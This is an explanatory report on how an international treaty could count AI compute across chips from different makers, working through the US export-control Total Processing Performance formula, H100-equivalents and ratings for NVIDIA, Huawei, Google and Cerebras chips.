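# Counting AI compute across different makers' chips under a treaty

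## What a treaty would count, and the terms needed to count it

AI compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs fit a large body of data. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, working together for weeks or months. Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit this capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and notes that a threshold can be a total amount of computation, a processing speed, or a figure called Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles.

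The reasons for limiting chips rather than another ingredient of AI are mostly practical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists five: frontier AI needs a lot of compute, large installations are easy to notice, hardware can't be copied the way data can, its capacity can be measured, and very few companies make it. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Other ingredients are harder to account for because electricity has many other uses, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, and data and algorithms take up little space.

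All of this assumes that an inspector can put a Huawei chip and an NVIDIA chip into the same sum.

### A stock, a rate and a total

The fullest attempt to put numbers on such limits is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It contains a complete draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they used computation as a proxy. Their draft deals with three different quantities, which are easy to confuse because all three are called "compute".

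The chips a party holds are a stock, like the warheads in an arsenal. The draft requires a register of all chips in large clusters, with their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Each party would update its register at least every 90 days.

A connected cluster's size is the number of operations per second its chips can perform when they work on one job. The draft's unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one H100 SXM, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

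A training run is measured by the total number of operations it uses. The draft treaty bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train and would have broken the ban.

A simple product connects the rate to the total:

operations = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × seconds

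Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a real workload achieves. It is always below one, because some circuits wait for data or have no work to do. The draft puts the peak of an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them reach 1.58 × 10^16. At that speed a run of 10^22 operations takes 7.3 days, which matches the "around one week" that Scher and colleagues give. Their figure therefore assumes chips that never fall below their 16-bit peak. With an illustrative utilisation of 40%, the times are:

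| Cluster | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The cap on unmonitored clusters thus enforces the training ban in places inspectors don't visit, because a forbidden run on 16 chips is possible but hopelessly slow. The middle row matters because, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones.

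Even under a cap on clusters, a party's total stock of chips matters if developers learn to train one large model across many small sites. Otherwise, chips scattered in small groups could not train anything large. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes that developers will be able to train across many sites with little loss of efficiency.

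No treaty limiting compute is in force. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington in September 2026 ended without a binding AI agreement. The two sides agreed to keep talking and to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents. In November they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own draft does not exist. Harack and colleagues judge that states also lack the technical means to verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could have them after five years of serious effort.

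### Operations and number formats

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. To get one entry of the result, the chip takes a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, multiplies them number by number, and adds up the products. Each multiplication, together with adding its product to the running sum, is called a multiply-accumulate and by convention counts as two operations. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices gives 16 entries that take four multiply-accumulates each, for a total of 64 multiply-accumulates, or 128 operations.

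A FLOP is one operation on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures the total operations performed, and FLOP/s measures operations per second. Engineers often write "FLOPS" for both, which has caused much confusion in policy documents and would be a serious defect in a treaty.

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number and what those bits represent. In the common 16-bit format FP16, one bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten hold the digits. BF16 also has 16 bits but gives eight to the exponent and seven to the digits, so it covers a wider range with less precision. Chips also use 8-bit and 4-bit formats, and whole-number formats such as INT8, whose operations are not, strictly speaking, floating-point.

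A chip can do more operations per second when the numbers have fewer bits. A multiplier circuit combines every digit bit of one number with every digit bit of the other, so halving the digit bits shrinks that part of the circuit to about a quarter, and more multipliers fit in the same space. Shorter numbers also take less time to fetch from memory. Designers commonly aim to double speed each time the length halves. The H100, for example, goes from 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits to about 1,980 trillion at 8 bits. Any count of operations therefore needs a rule about number format, and the MIRI draft contains one.

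### Dies, packages and servers

"Chip" can mean either a die or a package. Factories print circuits on a silicon wafer and cut it into dies. A package holds one or more dies, usually with stacks of memory beside them, and is mounted on a circuit board. A server contains several packages, along with ordinary processors and network equipment. NVIDIA's H100 has one large processor die in its package, while NVIDIA's later B200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C each have two. An inspector enforcing a limit on the number of "chips" would get different totals from counting dies and counting packages, which is one argument for limiting capacity instead.

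Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between a chip's processing units and its memory. When it is too low for the task, the chip's multipliers sit idle. Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between one chip and others, and it largely determines whether a thousand chips can work as one machine.

### Four ways to multiply a matrix

A GPU (graphics processing unit) began as a device for drawing images and remains the most general of the four families. NVIDIA's H100 has 132 largely independent processing blocks, each with four "tensor cores", which are circuits that multiply small tiles of a matrix. Software splits large matrices into tiles and distributes them among the blocks.

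Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) has far fewer and far larger multiplying circuits. Each is a grid of multiply-accumulate units that pass values to their neighbours in step, so the chip fetches a number once and uses it many times. The first TPU, from 2015, had one grid of 256 × 256 units running at 700 million cycles per second. Each unit did 2 operations per cycle, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip's peak speed was 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations per second, on 8-bit whole numbers.

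Huawei calls its Ascend chips NPUs, for neural processing units. Each Ascend 910 core has a "cube" unit, which uses 4,096 multiply-accumulate units to multiply two 16 × 16 matrices in one go. Separate circuits in the core handle the other steps of a neural network. The chip's granularity is between that of a GPU and that of a TPU.

The American company Cerebras makes nearly a whole wafer into one processor, the wafer-scale engine, instead of cutting it into many chips. The current generation, the WSE-3, was introduced in 2024 and has about 900,000 small cores, each with its own memory. Parameters stream across the wafer, and each value that arrives at a core triggers multiply-accumulates with the data the core already holds. The system does not need to send zeros.

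The arithmetic is the same for every chip, but makers' data sheets report peak performance in different ways. A published peak may refer to a package, a whole wafer, a server or a rack of servers, and to 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. It may also be a sparse rate, which includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, or a dense rate, which counts only the multiplications it carries out. The 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits on NVIDIA's H100 data sheet is a sparse rate, as marked in a footnote, and the dense rate is half that. Someone who compared headline numbers from several makers without adjusting for these differences could easily be wrong by a factor of two or four.

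### Measuring from outside the chip

A rating describes what a chip could do, so inspectors would need a measurement to find out what it did. NVIDIA, Huawei, Google and the British company Graphcore have all built or announced security features that might let a chip sign a record of its work, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is sceptical of relying on them. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken comparable features in leading companies' products. The United States and China would also each have to trust chips that the other may have designed or tampered with. Finally, makers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

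An external module, a tamper-evident device fitted outside the AI chip to measure or limit the chip's use for treaty inspectors, avoids some of these problems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small open-source processor that sits between the AI chip and its outside connections, with both sealed in one enclosure. The processor can read what goes in and out of the chip, and could certify that a training run stayed below a given number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. Rival states could use it in place of a neutral inspector, whom they are unlikely to find. Simpler modules could record only electrical power or network traffic, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that these cannot verify what happens inside the computation.

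States that distrust each other have good reason to want a module that works on any maker's chip, because they could audit one design instead of one per manufacturer, and neither side would have to accept the other's built-in meter. Such a module may also arrive sooner if it is retrofitted rather than built in. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with built-in modules would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace chips without them in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer begins work. Retrofitted modules could also go onto the chips of countries that are not allowed to buy NVIDIA's newest products. The paper includes compatibility with different types of chip among its 25 requirements for the design.

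Experts disagree about whether hardware-based verification between states can be built. The estimates that the UN board collected range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The goal is also disputed. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects that checking only total training FLOP would not stop covert development, and wants evidence that identifies every workload. A limit expressed in operations still needs a unit, whatever other evidence inspectors collect.

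### What a fair unit must do

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships by displacement, as a precedent for numerical caps. Its drafters had to define a "standard" displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel, before they could compare one navy's tonnage with another's. A treaty limiting AI compute would need a similar standard measure for chips from different makers.

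The measure has to be computable for every chip. Every AI chip has multiply-accumulate units and a clock, so the calculation above for the first TPU works in much the same way for the others. A count of tensor cores would fail because a TPU has none.

A rival must be able to check a chip's declared peak performance. Data sheets are weak evidence because a country declaring chips under a cap would want the peak to look low, whereas a company selling them wants it to look high. Timing a large matrix multiplication on a sample chip helps, but it gives only a lower bound on the peak, because the owner may have slowed the chip down beforehand.

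The unit should also be hard to game. If it counted packages, chipmakers would put more dies in each one, and if it counted only 16-bit operations, developers would switch to 8-bit operations.

Finally, the unit has to reflect AI capability to some extent, which conflicts with the other requirements. The time a chip takes to train a real model is probably a better guide to its usefulness than its peak rate. But that time depends heavily on software, and a party that wanted its chips to look slow could supply slow software. Scher and colleagues choose operations per second because they think memory and other properties matter less overall. Even if they are right, the unit covers only hardware. They cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year, so a limit fixed in any hardware unit would permit more capable models every year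 unless the parties kept lowering it.

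## Rating one chip by Total Processing Performance

Total Processing Performance comes from entry 3A090 of the United States export control list, which covers advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the whole entry with its technical notes. The Bureau is the part of the Department of Commerce that licenses sensitive exports, and its formula is short:

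TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The exporter works this out for each processing unit on the chip and adds up the results.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), uses the same definition and refers exporters back to those technical notes. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Its summary describes new licence requirements but no change to the formula or the thresholds.

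### What the technical notes settle

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 converts these to operations, the unit used in data sheets. A data-sheet figure in TOPS or TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) therefore already equals 2 × MacTOPS and only needs to be multiplied by the bit length.

The bit length is "the largest bit-length of the inputs to the multiply operation". This matters for chips that multiply numbers of unequal length, such as a 4-bit parameter by a 16-bit value passing through the network. Such an operation counts as 16-bit, so a chip that does 500 trillion of them per second has a TPP of 8,000. Using the shorter input would give 2,000. The bit length of the running sum, to which the chip adds each product, does not count. AI chips often keep this sum in 32 bits while multiplying 16-bit numbers, so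 counting it would double their ratings.

Most AI chips handle several number formats, so the exporter calculates a TPP for each and declares the highest. In the Bureau's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. For chips that can skip multiplications by zero, only the dense rate, which is the rate without skipping, counts.

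The notes are less clear about what "peak" means. They define MacTOPS as the highest rate theoretically possible, but the next sentence says it is assumed to be the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. The two could differ under a cap, because a low figure helps the owner.

The natural reading of the formula is that a package with several dies gets one rating that includes all of them, but a treaty should say so outright. The formula covers all processing units "on the integrated circuit" and does not mention packages, so "integrated circuit" could be read narrowly to mean a single die. However, the rest of the entry counts the transistors of the final packaged chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) also tells exporters to add up the area of all the advanced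 logic dies in a package when they calculate performance density, the ratio of TPP to chip area. It would make little sense to divide one die's TPP by the area of two.

### The H100, step by step

The H100 has 132 × 4 = 528 tensor cores. On 16-bit numbers each one does 512 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, and NVIDIA's peak figure assumes 1.83 billion cycles per second. The calculation is then:

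- 528 × 512 × 1.83 billion = 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so MacTOPS is 495
- 2 × 495 = 990 trillion operations per second
- 990 × 16 bits = a TPP of 15,840

The 990 on the second line is the dense rate derived from the data sheet, so most people would start there. The first line is still useful to an inspector because it relies on the chip's design and clock speed, which are harder to misstate than an advertised performance figure.

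The next step is to repeat the calculation for the other formats:

| Format on the H100's tensor cores | Dense rate (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| TF32 | 495 | 32 | 15,840 |
| FP16 and BF16 | 990 | 16 | 15,840 |
| FP8 and INT8 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

The last two rows differ by 8 only because of rounding, since the 16-bit rate is closer to 989.5. TF32 could count as 32 bits or 19, because the chip stores each number in 32 bits but uses only 19 of them when it multiplies. At 19 bits, the TPP would be about 9,400. The choice doesn't affect the H100's rating, because the highest result counts and the 16-bit format already gives 15,840.

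The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. The two chips have the same TPP because the formula does not include memory.

Exporters must add up all of a chip's processing units, but the notes do not define a processing unit. Besides its tensor cores, the H100 has ordinary arithmetic circuits that can do 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, which is a TPP of 2,144. If these circuits counted separately, the H100 would rate about 17,980, which is 14% more than the usual figure of 15,840. The usual figure leaves them out, probably rightly, because the two kinds of circuit share the same supply of data and instructions and could hardly both run at their peak. The same question would arise for any maker's chip with a similar mix of circuits.

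### How ratings go wrong

Most mistakes are off by a factor of two. Someone who takes the sparse 16-bit rate from the H100's data sheet, 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplies it by 16 gets 31,664, twice the correct rating. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives the correct rating, because 1,979 is also the dense 8-bit rate. Someone who mistakes the dense 16-bit rate, 990, for MacTOPS and doubles it before multiplying by 16 gets 31,680. A reviewer who found an H100 declared at about 31,700 would know that the rating was wrong but not which mistake the owner had made.

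Under a cap, overstating a chip's TPP mostly hurts the party that does it, and that party will probably correct the error. Understatement is the bigger worry. Some makers publish multiply-accumulates rather than operations, and if the rater forgets to double them, an H100 comes to 7,920, half the correct figure. Rating only one die of a two-die package also halves the result. NVIDIA's two-die B200 does about 2,250 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 36,000, or 18,000 per die. The difference matters legally in the United States, where the Bureau reviews applications to sell chips to China case by case if the chips' TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below a separate limit. Above either limit, it presumes refusal. A B200 rated by a single die would pass the TPP test, even though the full package is well over the limit.

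### The thresholds and the H100-equivalent

Entry 3A090 has two tiers, defined by TPP and performance density. A chip is in the upper tier, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A chip is in the lower tier, 3A090.b, if its TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and its density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 that places a chip in the upper tier regardless of density.

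Purpose also matters, because a chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. An agency that can read a company's advertising and punish it for lying may be able to apply this test, but in a treaty the test would encourage relabelling of chips.

Dividing a TPP by 15,840, the value that MIRI's draft treaty assigns to one H100, converts it to H100-equivalents. The table gives the converted figures for the limits above, the draft's cap on unmonitored clusters, and a limit in the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre if they know that it will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies based in China or certain other countries.

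| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest TPP in 3A090 (dense chips only) | 1,600 | 0.10 |
| Lower tier, 3A090.b | 2,400 | 0.15 |
| Upper tier, 3A090.a | 4,800 | 0.30 |
| Case-by-case review for China | 21,000 | 1.3 |
| MIRI's cap on an unmonitored cluster | 253,440 | 16 |
| Remote access from one data centre | 12,000,000 | 758 |

One H100 has a TPP of 15,840, and sixteen H100s together perform 15,840 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The figures happen to match because the number of bits and the number of chips are both 16, and a reader of the draft treaty could confuse them. A declaration that gives "15,840" without a unit could mean either one chip or a cluster at the cap.

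Dividing the H100's TPP by 16 gives its 16-bit speed, but this only works for a chip whose TPP was calculated at 16 bits or would be the same if it were. For example, a chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 6,000 trillion at 4 bits has a TPP of 24,000, which comes from the 4-bit format. Dividing that by 16 gives 1,500 trillion operations per second, 50% more than the chip can do at 16 bits.

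### CPUs above the line

A formula based only on speed and bit length can cover processors that nobody meant to control. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University analysed more than 900 AI chip products and found that the thresholds already cover some CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. Tesla's D1 and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy may need a full licence for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appear to qualify for a faster procedure, in which the exporter notifies the Bureau and waits up to 25 days to hear whether it needs a licence.

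CSET doubts that the Bureau intended this. The Bureau's list of the kinds of chip that 3A090 covers includes GPUs, TPUs and several others but not CPUs, which it did name in a separate control on weaker chips. The overlap arises because CPU designers have started to put matrix-multiplying circuits into their cores, since sending data to a separate AI chip takes time and requires software that is harder to write. The D1 is a weaker example of accidental coverage than the others because Tesla built it to train neural networks.

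Makers rarely publish a CPU's operations per second, so CSET calculated them for most of these products:

operations per second = operations per core per cycle × number of cores × cycles per second

The last term is a problem. A CPU has a guaranteed base speed and a higher "boost" speed that it can hold for a while when it is cool enough, and the Bureau has not said which one counts. Intel's Xeon 8592+ has 64 cores, and each can do 2,048 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers. At 2.9 billion cycles per second, its boost speed with all cores busy, it does 380 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of about 3,040. At its base speed of 1.9 billion cycles the TPP is about 1,990. The first figure is above the 2,400 line and the second is below it. (Both are above 1,600, but that line applies only to denser chips.)

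CSET uses the all-core boost speed where the maker gives one and the base speed otherwise, and it has asked the Bureau for a standard. Its method is reasonable for research but would be a poor rule for a treaty, because a maker could lower its chips' ratings by not publishing a boost speed. The choice of clock speed also affects GPU ratings, though less. The H100 can run at up to 1.98 billion cycles per second, and at that speed the calculation above gives a TPP of about 17,130, or 8% more than the accepted figure.

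At 3,040 TPP each, 84 of these Xeons would exceed the MIRI draft's cap of 16 H100-equivalents, and an ordinary cloud data centre has thousands of CPUs. If every chip with a TPP counted, inspectors would have to monitor much of the world's web hosting. Exempting all CPUs, however, would leave some AI compute uncounted. As far as CSET knows, developers use CPUs mostly to run finished models rather than to train new ones. Alibaba Cloud advertises Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and the South Korean company Naver has replaced NVIDIA GPUs with them for some applications. The exemption would also cover any training chip whose maker could plausibly call it a CPU.

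One compromise would be to exempt CPUs with a TPP below 4,800. That would exempt the Xeon but not the D1, which does 362 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and so has a TPP of about 5,790. The exemption would probably work for a few years at most, since CSET expects a growing share of CPUs to exceed the thresholds.

CSET also describes how easily a maker can lower a chip's rating. Intel switched off one set of arithmetic instructions on its 2021 Alder Lake CPUs, first through microcode, which is low-level software, and later by physically disabling the circuits. A treaty should let only physical changes lower a chip's rating, because an owner with the right software could reverse the microcode change.

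### Whether a treaty should adopt it

The best argument for TPP is that outsiders can calculate it. CSET rated hundreds of products from data sheets and news articles, without handling a chip or asking any government for information. Exporters already calculate it for their licence paperwork. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the entry, it said that one aim was to simplify the calculations. A commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could follow the original rule. The present formula needs a speed and a bit length, so negotiators would not have to agree on a test program, who writes it or how well each side has tuned it.

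Because TPP is calculated without running a test program, it describes a speed no real workload reaches. For its CPU figures, CSET had to assume perfect cooling, data already in place beside the arithmetic circuits, no wait for memory and no operation that depends on the result of another. This makes TPP misleading for comparisons, because chips fall short of their peak by different proportions. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 chips with a TPP of 15,840. The chips sustain 45% of their peak during training in the first country and 25% in the second, which has weaker software. A run of 10^24 operations takes 26 days in the first country and 47 in the second, but both countries would count as having 1,000 H100-equivalents under a treaty that used TPP.

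This is seriously unfair, but rating chips by the speed they actually achieve would reward slow software, and the second country's counted holdings would grow each time its programmers improved their code. A chip's peak rate doesn't change with the software it runs. It also errs in the direction an inspector would prefer, since it measures what the chip could do in the hands of the best engineers.

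It is harder to decide whose TPP figures to trust. Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, factories that make advanced logic chips must presume that each one belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. A statement of the chip's TPP and density can rebut this presumption, but only if it comes from a designer that the Bureau has approved or authorised, and designers based in China cannot be authorised. For other designers' chips, the Bureau relied on a physical property instead. The factory or packaging company could rebut the presumption by attesting that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors, with somewhat higher limits in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The November 2026 rule narrows these routes further for designers in some countries, according to Morrison Foerster. A treaty between the United States and China would have to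 rely on Chinese designers' TPP figures, which the United States does not do now.

Chip makers have also designed chips to fall just under a TPP threshold. NVIDIA made several chips for China by disabling cores or connections, including the H20. It does 148 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 2,368, slightly below the threshold of 2,400. This is mainly a weakness of limits on single chips. A treaty that caps total TPP gives makers no reason to design chips this way, because every chip's TPP counts toward the total. For example, 107 H20s would use almost exactly as much of the allowance as 16 H100s.

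Chinese negotiators might also understandably dislike TPP because it comes from the 2023 American rule, whose stated purpose is to restrict China's access to technology for modernising its military. An earlier American measure of computer speed, described in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), at least came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of several dozen exporting countries, although China is not a member. The TPP formula does not depend on where a chip comes from, so the objection has more force against the thresholds, which the Bureau chose with particular exports in mind.

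A treaty that simply referred to "TPP as defined in 3A090" would let one party change the unit overnight, because the Bureau can rewrite that definition alone. Its 2025 correction to 3A090 took effect three days before the official journal printed it, and the November 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication, with public comments to follow. MIRI's draft avoids this by writing the formula into its own text, but its one-line version keeps the rule on dense rates and omits the rules on unequal inputs and on choosing among formats. It also has no rule on packages, so a party could defend declaring a B200 at either 18,000 or 36,000.

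## Applying the rating to NVIDIA, Huawei, Google and Cerebras chips

Parties to a treaty would begin by rating every type of chip they own. The table rates current chips from four makers. Each package gets one rating, which is its highest TPP in any format, counting only dense rates. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second. Makers often quote petaflops instead, and one petaflop per second is 1,000 trillion operations per second.

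| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 2.27 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 54,000 | 3.41 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 140,000 | 8.84 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 1,504 | none | 12,032 | 0.76 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 | 8,752 | 0.55 |
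| Huawei Ascend 950DT or 950PR, 32 cores | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 7,776 | 0.49 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT or 950PR, 28 cores | 425 | 804 | 1,561 | 6,800 | 0.43 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 1,836 | none | 14,688 | 0.93 |
| Google Ironwood (TPU7x) | 2,307 | 4,614 | none | 36,912 | 2.33 |
| Google TPU 8t | unknown | 6,300 | 12,600 | 50,400 | 3.18 |
| Google TPU 8i | unknown | 5,050 or 10,070 | 10,100 | 40,400 or 80,600 | 2.55 or 5.09 |
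| Cerebras WSE-3 (estimate) | 15,800 | unknown | unknown | 253,000 | 16 |

One Rubin counts as much as 16 of Huawei's fastest 950DTs. Under the MIRI draft's cap on unmonitored clusters, an owner could keep 28 of those 950DTs outside a monitored facility, or 21 of the older 910Cs, but only one Rubin.

### NVIDIA

NVIDIA publishes its 16-bit figure for the B200 as a sparse rate for a board of eight chips, so a rater has to divide twice:

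- 36,000 trillion operations per second, sparse, for eight chips
- 36,000 ÷ 2 = 18,000 dense
- 18,000 ÷ 8 = 2,250 per chip
- 2,250 × 16 bits = a TPP of 36,000

The 8-bit and 4-bit rates lead to the same TPP.

The B300 breaks this pattern because NVIDIA raised the dense 4-bit rate by half but left the 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point rates unchanged. Its TPP therefore rises by half, although a developer training in those floating-point formats gets no extra arithmetic speed. NVIDIA also cut the rate for INT8, the 8-bit whole-number format, from 4,500 trillion operations per second to fewer than 200 trillion per chip. The B300 would therefore run INT8 models much more slowly than the B200, despite its higher rating.

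Even the name "B300" covers versions with different ratings. The 13,500 in the table is for the version on eight-chip boards. Elsewhere NVIDIA lists 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second for the same generation. That figure fits the version in its rack systems, where each chip can draw up to 1,400 watts. That version has a TPP of 60,000.

NVIDIA lists two 4-bit speeds for Rubin, which is now in full production. The "inference" (running a finished model) speed is 50,000 trillion operations per second and sparse, while the "training" speed is 35,000 trillion and dense. Only the dense speed counts, so Rubin's TPP is 140,000 rather than 200,000. The 8-bit speed also gives 140,000, but the 16-bit speed gives only 64,000, or 4 H100-equivalents, so more than half of Rubin's rating depends on counting formats shorter than 16 bits.

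NVIDIA also lists Rubin's speeds for 32-bit and 64-bit matrix operations that software emulates on the tensor cores. Each comes to a TPP of 12,800, far too low to affect the chip's rating. A treaty should exclude emulated formats anyway, since otherwise a software update could change a chip's rating.

Other sources' H100-equivalents may differ from those in the table. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, usually divides a chip's dense 8-bit rate by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. This gives the same figure for Rubin but puts the B300 at 2.27 instead of the table's 3.41. Anyone checking a country's declared total against Epoch's production estimates would need to convert them to the same measure first.

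### Huawei

The Ascend 910C has two compute dies in one package, and each does 376 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

- 2 × 376 = 752 trillion operations per second
- 752 × 16 bits = a TPP of 12,032

One die alone would have a TPP of 6,016. The chip has no 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point formats, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* notes, but it runs INT8 at twice its 16-bit speed, which gives the same TPP. As a rough check, *Ascend 910*, a reference page on Huawei's chips, gives Huawei's figure of "up to" 300 petaflops for a system of 384 910Cs. That would be 781 teraflops per chip and a TPP of 12,500, about 4% above the usual figure, probably because Huawei rounded the total up.

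The 950, which entered commercial use in 2026, has a lower rating than the 910C mainly because it has less silicon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres each to two of about 400. Epoch's explanation for the smaller dies is that defects fall fairly evenly across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and the problem is worse in a less mature factory. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also notes the drop in TPP and suggests that Huawei may be struggling to make advanced chips at home. Huawei itself has given neither explanation.

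The 950 is better than the 910C in some respects. It does about 2,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, while the 910C's best speed at any length is 1,504 trillion, so a company that can run its model in 4 bits would get about a third more arithmetic speed from the 950. The 950DT also has about 25% more memory bandwidth than the 910C.

Published figures for the 950PR differ because Huawei sells the same design with different numbers of working cores. In September 2025 Huawei announced 2 petaflops at 4 bits for both the 950PR and the 950DT, which have the same compute dies but different memory. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) reports 1.56 petaflops for the 950PR card that Huawei launched in March 2026. According to Huawei's white paper, as summarised in *Ascend 910*, the full design has 36 cores, and each contributes about 55.75 trillion operations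 per second at 4 bits. All 36 cores therefore provide 2,007 trillion, while the 28 on the card provide 1,561 trillion.

The white paper describes the 950PR only in 32-core and 28-core versions, so the 2-petaflop figure applies to the full design and not to any 950PR on Huawei's list. Epoch AI nevertheless lists the 950PR at 2 petaflops.

The 950DT has the same problem, and its name doesn't distinguish the versions. Huawei sells a server with eight 950DTs that does 12,480 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 1,560 trillion per chip. It rates its 64-chip cabinet at 114,100 trillion, or 1,783 trillion per chip, so the server must contain the 28-core version and the cabinet the 32-core version. With the 36-core version, the name "950DT" covers TPPs of 6,800, 7,776 and 8,752. A party that declared its fastest 950DTs at the lowest of these would hide 22% of their capacity. A register therefore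 needs the number of working cores and evidence that nobody can switch the others back on.

### Which circuits Huawei includes

The 950's rating has another flaw. The 36-core version has a TPP of 8,028 at 4 bits, 8,272 at 8 bits and 8,752 at 16 bits. These should be the same, because the matrix circuits (Huawei's "cube" units) double their speed each time the bit length halves. They differ because Huawei adds in the speed of the vector units, which handle other steps of a neural network.

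Going from 8 bits to 4 adds 973 trillion operations per second. If that increase comes from the cube units doubling their speed, they must do 973 trillion at 8 bits and, by the same doubling, about 486.5 trillion at 16. That leaves about 60 trillion for the vector units at every bit length. The cube units alone have a TPP of about 7,784.

As the previous section explained, the H100's usual rating of 15,840 leaves out its ordinary arithmetic circuits. Comparing like with like gives:

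| | Matrix circuits only | With other arithmetic circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 7,784 | 8,752 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 17,980 |
| 950DT as a share of the H100 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Either rule would treat the two makers alike if applied to both. The 0.55 in the first table overstates the Huawei chip by about 12% because it uses one rule for Huawei and the other for NVIDIA, an error a rater could easily make when working from the published figures.

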